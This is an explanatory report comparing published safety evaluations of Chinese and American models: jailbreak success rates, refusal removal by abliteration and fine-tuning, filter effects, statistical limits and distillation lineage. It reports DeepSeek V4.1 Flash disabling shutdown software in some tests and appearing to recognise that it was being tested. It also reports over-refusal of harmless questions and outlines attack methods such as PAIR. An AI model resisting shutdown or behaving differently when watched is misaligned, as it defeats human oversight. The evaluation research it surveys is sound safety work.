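| Model | Attack success rate, plain | Attack success rate, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.33% | 18.00% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.33% | 11.07% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.00% | 2.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00% | 0.27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33% | 33.07% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.33% | 30.47% |

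The jailbreak rates appear to be averages over the five methods, so a model with a moderate rate could still be very vulnerable to one of them. For example, a model that failed every time against one method and resisted the other four would score 20%. Even Kimi K2.5's 0.73% rate applies only to these methods, and Mindgard later jailbroke its successor, K2.6.

V3.2-Speciale is a version of V3.2 that DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning. Tong and colleagues interpret its poor result as evidence that specialising a model for reasoning can make it less safe. But DeepSeek may have given this version less safety training, and comparing two finished models can't show which explanation is correct. Political content is unlikely to be the reason, because jailbreaks against Speciale succeeded least often in the misinformation category (36.8%, compared with 47.6% for illegal use).

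On scientific topics, by contrast, all 13 models gave answers that counted as harmful 23–29% of the time when asked plainly about hazardous biology, chemistry, pharmacy and similar subjects. The rates vary so little that they probably depend more on the questions than on the models' safety training. Jailbreaks raised Speciale's rate to 55.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 51.8%, but lowered Kimi K2.5's to 6.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5's to 1.6%. CAISI similarly found that jailbreaks made GLM-5.2's biology answers less detailed.

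### Disguised words in Chinese

Most jailbreak tests are in English, but Chinese speakers have their own ways of getting sensitive words past a filter. They may spell a word phonetically, swap its characters for ones that sound or look similar, or break it up with symbols. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested ten small Chinese models, with at most 8 billion parameters, against such disguises in *CSSBench*. The models came from the Qwen3 (Alibaba), Hunyuan (Tencent), MiniCPM4 and Pangu families.

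The benchmark has about 150 harmful requests in each of six areas, one of which is "public and political safety". It also includes 250 harmless questions that sound sensitive, some of which discuss politics indirectly. Refusing these counts as an error, so a model can lose marks for refusing political questions as well as for answering them.

Between about 31% and 39% of the disguised requests got unsafe answers. Rates were highest for adult content, at 53–77%, and lowest for privacy, at 5–14%. Political requests were in between, at 32–43%, so they don't explain the overall result. The disguises had the most effect on models that otherwise did fairly well. They raised the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B by an average of 48% relative to the same requests in plain Chinese, but changed little for the Hunyuan models.

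Zhou and colleagues rank the models by an error rate that combines unsafe answers with refusals of harmless questions. Qwen3-8B has the lowest rate, at 30.6%, while Hunyuan-1.8B has 41.1%. But Hunyuan-1.8B gave fewer unsafe answers, averaging about 31% across the six areas compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B, so someone concerned only about misuse would rank it above Qwen3-8B. Its combined rate is higher because, as the published figures imply, it refused roughly three-quarters of the harmless questions, while Qwen3-8B refused about one in six. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, also made the judge model, Qwen3Guard, which could favour Qwen's style of answer, although the smallest Qwen model came second from last.

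### Published results for 31 of 857 releases

These evaluations cover only a small part of what Chinese developers have released. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published results specific to the model for 31 of them, and only nine (1.1% of the 857) had such results at or before launch, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express.

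Published results counted if they covered harmful output, jailbreaks, refusals, toxicity, privacy or dangerous capabilities, but general statements that a developer had tested a model or trained it to be safe did not. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of all three dangerous capabilities it considered: cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

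The 3.6% figure covers only published tests, and companies may have run many others that they kept private. It also depends on how SemiAnalysis counted. According to Arab48, an Arabic news site, the firm checked model cards, launch notes and technical reports, and did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. A company that releases one model in ten sizes and tests only the largest would score 10%. By these rules, DeepSeek's evaluation of R1 would not count for the distilled models that many people run. It also could not have counted as available at launch, because it includes benchmark results that DeepSeek collected in April 2025, three months after releasing R1.

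SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages as a safety ranking, because the companies name and count versions differently. It gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but the American percentage could also be low if every small or experimental release were counted. The study shows how rarely buyers of Chinese models can find a safety result for their exact version, but not how much better American companies do.

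Chinese regulation may help explain what developers publish. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's capabilities. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns about models that deceive evaluators or bypass controls, but it imposes no mandatory duties based on how capable a model is. A developer focused on meeting the binding rules would have more reason to test for forbidden content than for skill at cyberattacks.

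Chinese groups outside the developers have begun to run some safety tests. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, another Reuters story, reports that Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October without funding or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests. It disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned only that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. It often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Fangcun studied how the model behaves as an agent, so its results give little information about how easily an attacker could remove the model's refusals.

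### Weaker cyber abilities and withheld weights

Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and did not publish the weights of the latest model in its flagship Qwen series.

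Real attacks had given the companies reason for concern. In October, the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

The companies were also responding to the government. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The banned technologies include AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies while the rules are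 still a draft.

The draft would restrict the export of weights and source code for large models that meet certain thresholds. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), these include having at least 2 trillion parameters, which would cover Kimi K3, and ranking in the world's top ten for performance, usage or safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports a threshold of $10^{26}$ computing operations. API access would remain unrestricted.

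The effect on open weights is less clear. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and the government promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. The government may therefore let most releases continue while gaining the power to stop a particular one. A ban based on what a model can do also gives developers a stronger reason to reduce the model's abilities than to improve its refusals. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since giving away a flagship model costs it revenue.

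### Whether a missing ability stays missing

In principle, removing an ability from a model should survive fine-tuning better than training the model to refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues found that refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge almost intact. An attacker who removes the refusals can therefore use that knowledge, unless the developer has removed the ability itself and made the model less capable.

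The attacker then has to teach the missing skill. Ordinary fine-tuning requires data that demonstrate it. The attacker can also let the model practise hacking and reward it for success, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but this costs far more than abliteration. The difference could matter for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because FAR.AI had already shown that a few supplied words could get past nearly all its refusals.

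The durability of the reduction probably depends on the method. A model that never trains on offensive material may never learn the skill. Training a finished model to do badly on offensive tasks may leave the skill intact, and a short fine-tuning run could then restore it, much as fine-tuning removes refusals. Xiaojian Li, Fangcun's founder, told Bloomberg that stripping such material from training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but can't eliminate the risk.

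Cyber skills are also hard to separate from useful coding skills, because a model that writes and debugs code well already has much of what attackers and defenders need. Improving a model's defensive skills may restore some of its offensive ability. Users can supply facts the model lacks through documents or web searches, though these are a poor substitute for practice at carrying out a long attack.

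Before release, developers could train the model on offensive tasks with increasing amounts of data and computing to find out how much of each it takes to restore the ability they removed. Bloomberg's report does not include these amounts for Hy4 or K3.1 Pro, or a measure of how much ability the two models lost.

Withholding a model's weights, as Alibaba did, prevents outsiders from altering the model unless someone steals or leaks the weights. It does not stop people from altering the copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 they have already downloaded.

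## Why the published scores do not form a ranking

The published percentages can't be used to rank the models by safety because evaluators ran them in different places, attacked them in different ways and counted different outcomes as failures. The table compares the main evaluations on these points.

| Evaluation | Where the model ran | System-level safeguards | Attack | Requests | What the score counts | Weights changed |
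|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, DeepSeek-R1 | Unclear | Unclear | Automated search for a jailbreak | 50 | Requests with at least one success | No |
| Murphy and colleagues, distilled R1 | Downloaded weights | None | Jailbreak-tuning | 60 | Average harmfulness, graded by a model | Yes |
| NIST, R1-0528 | Downloaded weights, according to Ticong | Probably none | A common jailbreak | Not in the release | Requests answered | No |
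| DeepSeek, R1 | DeepSeek's own systems | Tested on and off | Random jailbreak templates | 1,120 | Unsafe answers, labelled by GPT-4o | No |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, several models | Mostly developers' services | Unclear | None, then written jailbreaks | 120 plain, 96 jailbreaks | Harmful answers, by StrongREJECT's method | No |
| Struppek and colleagues, V4 Pro | DeepSeek's service | As DeepSeek sets them | Three prompt attacks | At least 223, judging by the rates | Successful attempts, judge not named | No |
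| CAISI, GLM-5.2 (cyber requests) | Downloaded weights | None added | Best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model | 30 | Full compliance, graded by models, plus keywords | No |
| SaferAI, GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's service | As Z.ai sets them | Cyber and biology tasks | Unclear | Refusals | No |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | Unclear | Unclear | Agent tasks | 41 exploit tasks and one network | Progress through the attack | No |
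| Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 | Downloaded weights for the edited model | None on the edited model | False authorisation, supplied reasoning, abliteration | 50 runs of each, and three refusal benchmarks | Runs in which the model engaged, and refusals | For abliteration only |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama and Qwen2.5 | Downloaded weights | None | Abliteration and fine-tuning | 1,111 | Compliance multiplied by accuracy | Yes |
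| Hossain and colleagues, Llama, Qwen and Mistral | Downloaded weights | None | Nine attacks | StrongREJECT's set | Harmfulness of models that kept their ability | In eight of the nine attacks |
| Full-size R1, V4 Pro or Kimi K3 with altered weights | Not among the evaluations examined here | – | – | – | – | – |

No two evaluations match in every column, so two scores for the same model can differ widely without either being wrong. For example, GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious requests in CAISI's evaluation but none of the tasks in SaferAI's.

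The last column matters most for open weights. Tests on the original weights measure how well a model's refusals work, while tests on altered weights measure how much of that refusal remains after the change. CAISI calls its GLM-5.2 results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used prompts alone. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) notes that most analysis of altered models has covered only refusal rates, one method at a time. The studies by Dombrowski et al. and Hossain et al. are exceptions because both also measured what the altered models could do.

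### One jailbreak or any of thirty

Suppose an evaluator tries 30 jailbreaks on a request, and each has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{30} = 1-0.95^{30} \approx 0.79.$$

The same answers from the same model would give a published score of 5% or 79%, depending on how the evaluator counts successful attacks. A single jailbreak succeeds 5% of the time on average, but at least one of the jailbreaks works on 79% of the requests.

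Cisco counted R1's failures the second way. CAISI used a method between the two, choosing the jailbreak that worked best on each model and reporting its success rate across all requests. This can also exaggerate a model's weakness. If all 30 jailbreaks had a true success rate of 5%, there would be about an 85% chance that at least one would succeed on four or more of 30 requests (13%) by luck.

CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking tests by using separate scenarios to choose the attacks, but it doesn't mention a second set of requests in its description of the cyber test. The effect can't have been large for GLM-5.2, which complied with few requests even under the best jailbreak, but it could matter when comparing models with close scores.

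Real jailbreaks do not succeed independently of one another. If each jailbreak succeeds on 5% of requests, the share of requests with at least one success can range from 5%, when they all succeed on the same requests, to 100%, when there are enough jailbreaks and each succeeds on different requests. Converting one kind of score into the other therefore requires the result for each jailbreak on each request.

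The choice of jailbreaks can also change how models compare. When Murphy and colleagues tried about a dozen on R1 and three closed models, the differences between models varied a lot from one jailbreak to the next. Averaged over all the jailbreaks, the gap between R1 and the other models was largest on requests about non-violent crimes, so a benchmark with more of those requests would make R1 look worse relative to the closed models.

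A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. CAISI advises adapting hijacking evaluations over time, because new attacks can succeed against systems that resist the known ones. But adapting the attacks to each model means the models no longer face the same test. One solution is to hold the attacker's effort constant. In its automated search for ways to hijack GLM-5.2, CAISI plotted the success rate of the best attack found so far against the number of attacks tried, and repeated the search five times. Readers can then compare models after the same number of attempts.

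### How much thirty requests can show

Even with identical methods, a small test can't separate models that are fairly close. Suppose one model complies with 3 of 30 requests and another with 6. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates and works better for small samples than the usual plus-or-minus margin. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ requests, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

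where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. With $n = 30$, the results are:

| Compliant answers | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 10% | 3.5% to 25.6% |
| 6 of 30 | 20% | 9.5% to 37.3% |

The second model complied twice as often, but the intervals overlap widely. Models can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to test the difference directly. By Fisher's exact test, two equally compliant models would differ at least this much about 47% of the time. A request-by-request comparison can be more sensitive if both models received the same requests. But even if the second model answered the same three requests as the first and three more, all three extra answers would come from the same model by chance a quarter of the time.

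An evaluator would need about 200 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 20%. HarmBench's 400 text requests are enough for that, but Cisco's 50 and CAISI's 30 are not.

Small tests can still reveal large differences. If the second model had complied with 27 of the 30 requests, its interval would run from about 74% to 97%, far above the first model's. A gap like the one NIST reported, 94% against 8%, is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, though other factors may have contributed to it.

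The interval also accounts only for sampling error. Testing three hundred more requests with a stated malicious purpose would narrow it but would not show how the model responds when the user gives no reason.

### Answers that comply but do not help

Counting compliance and grading harmfulness can rank two models in opposite orders. For example, one model might answer half of all harmful requests, but so vaguely that each answer scores only 0.3 out of 1 for harmfulness, while another answers a quarter of them and scores 1 each time. The first has twice the compliance rate (50% against 25%), but the second has the higher average harmfulness across all requests (0.25 against 0.15) and is probably more useful to a criminal.

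Usefulness is hard to grade, and automated judges make different mistakes on different attacks. Murphy and colleagues found an example with PAIR, a method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until it seems to work. The original request was for symptoms to describe to a doctor to get amphetamines for recreational use. PAIR turned it into a question about how a struggling fictional character might explain their difficulties to a healthcare professional. The answer could help only indirectly, if at all, but StrongREJECT's judge gave it a high harmfulness score.

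PAIR uses a language model to judge whether an attempt has succeeded, so its search can find harmless prompts that this judge wrongly counts as successes. If a judge makes this mistake on 1% of harmless answers, and the errors are independent, 30 failed attempts have a 26% chance of producing at least one false success. Cisco reduced this risk by having people help verify its jailbreaks.

Some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Murphy and colleagues tested one that tries to prevent refusals by forbidding the model to use a list of words, including common ones such as "however" and "it". Obeying keeps the model from refusing in its usual way, but also from writing normally. They thought StrongREJECT scores probably reflected at least part of this loss in quality.

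Judges can also miss harm, as Xu and colleagues' automated judge often did. If a judge misses more harm in one model's style of writing than in another's, the error can change the ranking as well as the scores.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to judge a model's visible reasoning. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek V4 Pro was told never to reveal a password in its final answer. The answer revealed none of it, but the reasoning that DeepSeek's service returned with the answer contained the whole password. A judge that reads only the final answer would pass the model. The leak is a serious failure if an application shows or stores the reasoning, but much less serious if the application discards it.

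Neither StrongREJECT nor CAISI's keyword score measures whether an answer is correct. Determining that requires someone with the relevant expertise or a safe practical test. An ability test like the one Struppek and colleagues ran on the jailbroken V4 Pro can't show that each harmful answer was correct either.

### Rankings from companies that sell protection

Commercial firms publish the tests that look most like league tables. Three of these tests cover several Chinese models, and each shows how much a model's rank can depend on the measure used.

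F5 Labs is part of F5, which sells testing and protection for AI systems. Its Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) measures resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, with higher scores for safer models. Scores can vary widely within one developer's model family, so a high score for one Alibaba model does not show that Alibaba's models are generally more secure than Z.ai's. In July 2026, Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model scored 81.13 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, but a smaller Qwen3.5 model, with 122 billion parameters, scored only 31.

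The same 122-billion-parameter model did very well on F5's other index, the Agentic Resistance Score, which covers sustained attacks on agents. It scored 89.81, which put it in the top ten. Two more Qwen3.5 models joined it there:

| Qwen3.5 model | CASI | Agentic Resistance Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 58 | 91.04 |
| 27B | 53 | 88.23 |
| 122B | 31 | 89.81 |

F5 also reports low general performance for these three models, between 16.0% and 29.3%. They may therefore resist some attacks because they cannot carry out the attacker's instructions. F5 advises customers to consider both indices and performance separately, and says a model's provider and family are not reliable guides to its security.

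Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, gave each model about 300 prompts for *What We Learned from Red Teaming the Latest Open Source Generative AI* and reported two measures. Moonshot's Kimi K2 gave safe responses 81% of the time, compared with 87% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. But Kimi scored higher on jailbreak resistance, with 42% compared with 32% for QwQ. This reversal is weak evidence by itself, because Holistic AI doesn't say how many of the prompts were jailbreaks. If there were 100, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance.

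Tests by two vendors show a larger reversal. Holistic AI scored DeepSeek at 87% and Kimi at 42% on jailbreak resistance, while Ubicloud scored Kimi at 100.0 and DeepSeek at 93.5. The vendors used different tests and different model versions. Holistic AI tested DeepSeek V3.2 Exp and Kimi K2, and Ubicloud tested their successors, V4 Pro and K2.6. Part of the change may be a real improvement in Kimi, because Tong and colleagues found K2.5 much harder to jailbreak than K2.

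Ubicloud commissioned its study from the firm Superagent. Claude Opus 4.8, which came first, also helped run the study and write it up. Superagent first tested four models on public benchmarks. It then used GLM-5.2 to find weak points in the first-round scores and devise new attacks on each model. In this second round, harmful content in a model's reasoning counted as a failure. The table gives both sets of scores, where higher is safer. Nemotron is an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia.

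| Model | Prompt injection, public tests | Prompt injection, new attacks | Jailbreaks, public tests | Jailbreaks, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 58.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 99.4 | 8.3 | 99.5 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.0 | 58.3 | 93.5 | 25.0 |

The models' average scores across the study's five areas put them in the same order in both rounds, with Claude first and DeepSeek last. But on prompt injection alone, DeepSeek moved from last place to second. Each score in the second round is based on only 12 to 15 attack ideas, so DeepSeek's lead over Kimi could be chance. Its lead over Nemotron is less likely to be chance, but the models faced different attacks. Ubicloud warns against reading the second round as a precise ranking.

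DeepSeek's score of 59.0 on the public injection tests also depends heavily on how Ubicloud averaged them. Ubicloud gave the two benchmarks equal weight. DeepSeek failed eight of the ten scenarios in one, and the average implies that it passed 500 of the 510 cases in the other. Counting every case equally would have raised its score to about 96.5 and reduced its gap with Claude from 41 points to less than four. Neither method is obviously right, since the ten scenarios may be more realistic than the 510 cases.

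V4 Pro's scores differed even between two benchmarks of plain harmful requests. It scored 70.5 on HarmBench and about 98 on StrongREJECT, the latter implied by the published average. ITmedia reported that the edited version of GLM-5.3 also refused more often on StrongREJECT than on HarmBench. HarmBench's copyright requests, which DeepSeek blamed for R1's poor result, may explain part of the difference.

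### Filters on one side of the comparison

Ubicloud thinks Claude withstood the new attacks mainly because of the filters and other protections Anthropic runs around the model. Ubicloud presents this as an interpretation, which its study can't test because Superagent reached Claude only through Anthropic's API.

Filters alone can produce a gap as large as the one between R1-0528 and the American models in NIST's comparison. Ubicloud cites Anthropic's own tests, in which filters on inputs and outputs cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Those tests used different models and attacks from NIST's, so they don't show how much filters contributed to the gap NIST measured.

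In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left filters on for only the American models, to match how people would use each kind of model. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between Claude through an API and GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It is also fair for estimating what each model would give someone who wants to misuse it, since that person would not add a filter to GLM-5.2.

The comparison is less fair for a company that would add its own filter to an open-weight model or buy access from a developer that runs a filter. In DeepSeek's own tests, its filter stopped most of R1's unsafe answers to jailbreaks.

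Published scores are a misleading measure of safety training when a closed model has an output filter and an open model does not. Suppose both models have identical training and each gives harmful answers to 40% of jailbroken requests. If the closed model's filter stops nine in ten of these answers, the published rates will be 4% for the closed model and 40% for the open one, and the closed model will seem much better trained. Even a closed model with far worse training, which would give harmful answers 80% of the time without its filter, would score 8% and look five times as safe as the open one.

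Evaluators also configure models differently from one test to another. For the joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' filters to measure ability. The assessment found that K3's safeguards were weak, but it therefore has no comparable result for the American models with their safeguards on.

Ubicloud handled filters differently, excluding any prompt that a provider blocked before it reached the model. This happened three times with Kimi. The exclusion keeps input filters from raising a model's score, but the stated rule covers only input filters, so output filters could still have raised scores.

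A score that counts only harmful answers also does not show how often a filter blocks legitimate requests. According to Ubicloud, the protections on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were at first so strict that they blocked the message "hello". A filter that blocked everything would get a perfect safety score unless the test, like XSTest, also included harmless requests.

Testing each closed model with and without its filters would separate the effect of the filters from the effect of the training. Outsiders usually can't do this, but CAISI already had versions of Claude and GPT models with the filters off for its ability tests. It could send those versions the same malicious requests and publish both sets of results. Anthropic has also released one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 with the full protections and Mythos 5 without them for vetted users, so an evaluator with access to both could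 measure the difference directly.

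## What comparisons between model lineages can show

If a Chinese model did worse than an American one when evaluators used the same requests, attack, filters and scoring for both, they would know which model was weaker but not why. They could attribute the difference to the developer's country only if the models were alike in every other way, and finished models from different companies never are.

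### What varies along with origin

Two models from different countries usually also differ in base model, size, architecture, reasoning training, safety data, language mix and release date. Any of these could affect how often a model refuses or how well its refusals survive an attack.

Release date alone can go with a large gap. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran a common set of 46 tests on 121 models. On jailbreak resistance, scored out of 100, each American developer's newer model did much better than its older one:

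| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 70.5 | Claude 4.5: 98.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 51.4 | GPT-5: 90.2 |
| xAI | Grok 3: 47.4 | Grok 4: 73.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8, almost the same as GPT-4o, which came out eight months earlier. Comparing R1 only with GPT-5 could make their 38-point gap look like a difference between countries, even though OpenAI's own earlier model did no better than R1. The researchers left the vendors' filters on, so better safety training may not account for all of the gains.

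A model's country of origin predicts little about its scores in these results. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.5, the highest of any model and nearly 48 points above DeepSeek-R1, which is also Chinese. On a separate measure of how models handle harmful content, R1 scored higher than Qwen, 97.4 to 85.6.

Size seems to matter most among small models. The overall score, which also covers factual accuracy, privacy and secure coding, rose from 59.0 for the Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 for the one with 4 billion, but only about three more points between 4 billion and 27 billion. Architecture made little difference to Qwen's jailbreak resistance. Two Qwen3.5 mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, scored 99.2 and 98.7. Architecture could matter more for weight attacks, because training settings that work on one architecture may work badly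 on another.

Safety data are harder to compare because developers disclose so little about them. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) collects what four of them have published. Meta describes two stages of safety training for Llama, using data that teach it to refuse unsafe requests without refusing borderline ones. Alibaba lists safety among several aims in choosing Qwen's training data, and Google does much the same for Gemma. Mistral's report on its 7B model mentions no safety training. A poor result for that model probably reflects a lack of safety training rather than its French origin.

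The content of a model's safety training data also affects how fair a fine-tuning test is. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), whose experiments included two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, found that refusals last longer when the safety data are less similar to the data used in later fine-tuning. The same harmful examples may therefore be a harder test for one developer's model than for another's. Outsiders can't correct for this without seeing the safety data.

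The mix of languages can affect both whether a model refuses and the content of its refusals. In one test of excessive caution, R1 answered a nonsense question about denying visas to purple carrots by stating that China consistently advocates equality. The answer clearly reflects R1's Chinese origin, but it doesn't show whether R1 would help with a cyberattack. A more serious problem is that developers may put most of their safety work into one language, so testing only in English could favour some models over others.

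### Whose safety training a distilled model has

DeepSeek's distilled models are hard to assign to one developer. According to the model card reproduced in DeepInfra's *DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B*, DeepSeek built the 70-billion-parameter version on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already safety-trained. The 8-billion-parameter version started from a Llama base model without that training. DeepSeek then fine-tuned both on examples from R1.

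The larger model's refusals therefore come from both whatever survived of Meta's safety training and whatever the model learned from R1's answers. The smaller model's refusals must come mostly from R1's answers. FAR.AI's first fine-tuning experiment used the larger model, so the model's good behaviour before the attack may come as much from Meta's training as from DeepSeek's.

In February 2025, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* compared the 70B model with the Llama model it started from, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were safe.

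| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled R1 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers on company and government policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
| Safe answers to cyberattack requests | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| Safe behaviour with a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% |
| Conversations without a phishing attempt | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% |
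| Successful prompt injections | 25.1% | 39.0% | 34.3% | 40.2% |

(Higher is safer in the first four rows, and lower is safer in the last two.)

The first two columns are an unusually clean comparison because the models have the same architecture and size, and one was derived from the other. The distilled model did worse on five of the six tests. Its largest drop, 27 points with the code interpreter, is far too large to be chance, though the five-point drop on 377 cyberattack requests could be. The researchers conclude that distillation reduced safety in all their safety tests, but jailbreaks succeeded less often against the distilled model than against Llama.

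DeepSeek's fine-tuning probably weakened much of Meta's safety training. The comparison can't show whether learning to reason was responsible, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken refusals. The researchers suspect this effect contributed. They also tested only one distilled model, so the result may not hold for the smaller Llama version or the four versions based on Qwen.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), a Chinese-language study, found six distilled models 2.17% less accurate at identifying risky content than the models they started from. Extra safety training raised the accuracy of R1 and its distilled versions by 10.72% and left their reasoning ability about the same. The weakness therefore came at least partly from DeepSeek's training, and others could repair it without changing the base model.

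Deniz and colleagues also compared two ways of distilling into the same starting models. On a measure of how well models cope with altered wording in ordinary language tasks, training on R1's outputs cut one score from 56.9 to 2.6. Another developer's method, Cogito, lowered the Llama model's score far less and raised the Qwen model's. The results show that models with the same base can end up very different, but not that jailbreaks became easier.

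R1 and V3 also share a base model, but DeepSeek trained each separately from there. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how R1's training alternated between training on example answers and reinforcement learning. Because V3 received its own later training, a difference between the two models could come from R1's reasoning training, V3's safety training or several other choices.

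The evidence on R1 and V3 is also inconsistent. In the February study, R1 resisted jailbreaks better than V3, but in DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without its filter did much worse. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and suggests that R1 had not received extensive safety training. The two models share a base model, which rules out several possible explanations for a difference in safety, but which one appears safer still depends on the test.

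### The distillation hypothesis for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 may have a mixed lineage too, although the evidence is disputed. In February 2026, before K3 existed, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused Moonshot of collecting over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at skills such as coding, tool use and computer vision. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports doubts about the timing, because K3 appeared only 15 days after Fable's public release.

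*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for these claims. *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (The Insider) describes some indirect evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. But K3 could have learned this from conversations with Claude that people had posted online. The Insider adds that Beijing has called earlier accusations of this kind groundless.

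The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's weak cyber results. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, although it did well on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so a developer that collected Claude's answers would get plenty of ordinary code but few exploits. A model trained on those answers might learn to program well without learning to build attacks.

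The distillation explanation is only a hypothesis. UK AISI and CAISI, which measured the gap, do not mention distillation in their assessment. As support, The Decoder points out that the American models showed strong cyber abilities once the evaluators had switched off the models' filters. But those results show only that a gap exists, and it could have several other causes.

Moonshot may simply have given K3 less practice at finding and exploiting flaws. Weaker generalisation is another possibility. In UK AISI's earlier tests, open-weight models lagged further behind on long attacks than on narrow cyber tasks. Import AI (2026), a newsletter that discusses those tests, suggests that open-weight models may sometimes generalise less well than their benchmark scores imply. K3's two cyber tests both required long chains of steps, so weaker generalisation could explain its results without any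 distillation from Claude.

Evaluators could partly separate these explanations by giving K3 long programming projects that Anthropic's filters would allow. If K3 trailed just as far on those, gaps in filtered training data probably wouldn't explain its weakness. If it trailed only on subjects that the filters block, including dangerous biology, that explanation would be much more plausible.

Distillation could in principle pass on refusals as well as skills. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Kimi's default behaviour matched Claude's safety profile on the test items. Other Western frontier models also matched that profile, so the similarity is weak evidence that Kimi learned its behaviour from Claude.

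### Two GLM models with one base

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 make a better comparison because Z.ai built both on the same base model and announced them only two months apart. A difference in their results therefore can't be due to the developer, country or base model. Unless the evaluators tested them differently, it must come from what Z.ai did after training the base model.

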